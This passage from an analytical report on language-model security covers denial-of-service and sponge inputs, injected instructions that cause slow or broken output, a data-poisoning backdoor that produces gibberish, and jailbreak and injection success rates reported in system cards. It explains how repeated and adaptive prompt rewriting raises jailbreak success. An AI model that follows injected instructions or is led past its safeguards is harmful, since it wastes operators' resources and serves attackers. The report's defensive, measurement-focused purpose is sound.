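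The attacker can do either with many requests that each need little computation or a few that need a lot. MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* lists very long inputs, requests for very long outputs and problems that need complex reasoning as ways to make a language model use more computation. It also mentions "sponge examples", inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible. A few such inputs may be harder to notice than a flood of requests.

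Some of these attacks are also prompt injections. Vassilev and colleagues describe planted text that instructs a model to carry out a slow task before it answers, or not to use its search tool. Another kind instructs the model to replace letters with lookalike characters, which breaks whatever software reads the output next. These injections work only if the model obeys them, so Jatmo should reduce them about as much as it reduces other injections. A sponge example works without the model obeying an instruction, so there is no reason to expect a defence against injected instructions to protect against it.

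The clearest measured result on availability comes from Souly and colleagues, who used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that produces gibberish. For attacks on a model already in use, the only results are two nonsense outputs in the original Jatmo test. The injections in that test were not meant to cause nonsense, so an attacker who tried to cause it would presumably succeed more often. Neither experiment measured computing costs.

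A rough calculation shows what the shop might lose. Suppose that reading one token costs one unit and writing one costs five. Ten reviews of 100 tokens each, with a summary of 100 tokens, then cost

$$1{,}000 + 5 \times 100 = 1{,}500$$

units. If a rival's review sets the model writing until it hits a limit of 2,000 tokens, the cost is $1{,}000 + 5 \times 2{,}000 = 11{,}000$, more than seven times as much. With a limit of 150 tokens it would be only 1,750. The shop could also update each summary once a day, so that a thousand new reviews don't cause a thousand runs. These measures protect the budget, but shoppers still see a broken summary until someone removes the review.

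### What model makers report

When AI companies release a major model, they publish a system card, which describes what the model can do and how they tested it. Anthropic and OpenAI both report jailbreaks separately from prompt injections, but organise the results differently.

Developers' system cards group prompt injection and jailbreaks differently. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, places injection under agent safety, next to the malicious use of coding agents, and covers harmful requests in conversation elsewhere. The card for Fable 5.2, from November, also covers injection in its chapter on agents, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single robustness chapter that covers prompt injection, static jailbreaks, and jailbreaks spread over several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) places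 jailbreak robustness under safeguards, within its assessment of severe risks such as biological and cyber threats, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The Astra card's robustness chapter has no separate heading for adversarial examples. Its hallucinations chapter examines wrong answers in cases that users flagged, not in inputs that an attacker altered. The Opus 5 card's summary of its agent tests lists malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection, but not adversarial examples. The omission is understandable, because the right answer depends on the task and the model's maker doesn't know what task each customer will set. A shop that wants to know whether reworded praise fools its summariser will have to test that itself.

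The companies also count success differently. The Claude figures in the table come from VentureBeat's report of the February 2026 Opus 4.6 card. The injection figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI published the jailbreak figures as refusal rates, so the table shows 100% minus those rates.

| Model | Attack | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
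|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injection while writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injection while operating a computer's screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injection while operating a computer's screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Injection while operating a computer's screen | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Injection typed by the user | Rate per attempt | 0.05% |
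| GPT-5.6 Sol | Injection in content an agent reads | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jailbreaks for help with cyberattacks | Rate per request | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks for help with cyberattacks | Rate per request | 8.5% |

The Claude rows show that a single figure can be a poor measure of a model's resistance to injection. The same model resisted every injection in a restricted coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical screen, an injection usually succeeded within 200 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 75 times as likely to follow an injection in material it had fetched as one that the user typed. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, wrote the user's injections, so a different attacker might have produced a different ratio.

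A newer model can be less well protected than the one it replaces. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections. Anthropic disclosed this in the card, but the reviewers object that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Customers who upgrade should therefore read the new model's detailed results rather than assume the old ones still apply.

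### From one attempt to a hundred

A success rate of 1% per attempt sounds low. But the formula applied earlier to the attacks on Meta SecAlign, which subtracts the chance that every attempt fails, gives the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts as

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The chance of at least one success is about 63% whenever the number of attempts is large and roughly equal to one divided by the success rate. At 0.05%, the rate for injections typed by GPT-5.6 Sol's user, an attacker would need about 2,000 attempts to reach 63%, compared with 26 at a rate of 3.77%.

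The Claude results show how far off this calculation can be for real attempts. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance, eight attempts would give

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{8} \approx 79\%$$

and 200 would make success practically certain. In the actual test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%.

One likely reason is that some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Imagine 100 scenarios with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If the rate is 1% in every scenario, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. But the average is also 1% if the attack always works in one scenario and never works in the other 99. In that case, the attacker breaks only one scenario, no matter how many attempts they make.

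More generally, let $p_i$ be the success rate per attempt in scenario $i$, $k$ the number of scenarios and $\bar{p}$ the average rate. The share of scenarios that an attacker can expect to break within $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \;\leq\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^n$$

The two sides are equal for more than one attempt only if every scenario is equally vulnerable. So 63% is an upper limit for an attacker whose chance of success in each scenario stays the same across attempts. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed it, because their chance of success rises with each attempt. A developer can't work out the result of 200 attempts from the result of one, so they need a card that reports both.

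A jailbreak study by AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, is consistent with this. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks of the frontier models it tested came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal. These jailbreaks usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. Fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts on each model, which is still up to 100 successes per model.

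AI4I argues that the best models remain reliably breakable, and that with millions of interactions a day even a small success rate means a steady stream of harmful outputs. How many depends on the number of interactions that are attacks. If one in a thousand of a million daily conversations were an attack using a fixed template, a success rate of 0.2% would mean two successful attacks a day. There would be more if the attackers used software that rewrites its prompts.

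### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested both kinds of attack on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Phi, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They collected 94 injection scenarios and 73 jailbreak scenarios from forums, code repositories and research papers. They also tried five defences that need no retraining, including filtering the input, comparing its meaning with that of known attacks, and generating several answers and choosing among them.

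The models behaved very differently. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts that led the model through a chain of reasoning consistently got past them. This is discouraging because small organisations often run models of this size without the means to retrain them.

The study's injection results should not be compared with those for StruQ or Jatmo, though. For every attack they tested, Jaiswal and colleagues counted a response as vulnerable if it complied with an attempt to get around safety restrictions. By that standard, a CV scorer that follows a hidden instruction to print 10 would not count as vulnerable, even though the injection succeeded. They also counted an empty response as safe, which makes sense for a jailbreak, but an injection that makes a summariser return nothing has caused a denial of service.

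Even the study's own before-and-after comparison needs care, because the defended models faced more advanced prompts than the undefended models did in their first test. With 94 scenarios, a measured rate of 10% also has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, not counting mistakes by the language model that did most of the grading.

Changing a test set can change a model's failure rate even when the model stays the same. For its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI removed examples from a standard jailbreak test if all its models had been consistently safe on them, because nearly everything was passing. This makes differences between models easier to see but also makes each model look worse. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 requests, its failure rate is 2%. Removing 800 requests that every model handles safely raises that rate to 10%, with the same 20 failures. OpenAI also traced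 some of one GPT-5.2 model's apparent failures to problems with the grader.

Vassilev and colleagues say that the lack of reliable benchmarks makes results on defences against evasion and poisoning "routinely incomparable", because papers rest on different assumptions and methods. This applies at least as much to the companies' figures for jailbreaks and injections. The tested product can differ even when the model is the same. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Developers who use the API get the weaker protection unless their own prompt makes up the difference.

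The rules that define a jailbreak also change. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the model's safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A request that counted as a successful jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore be ordinary use of Fable 5.1.
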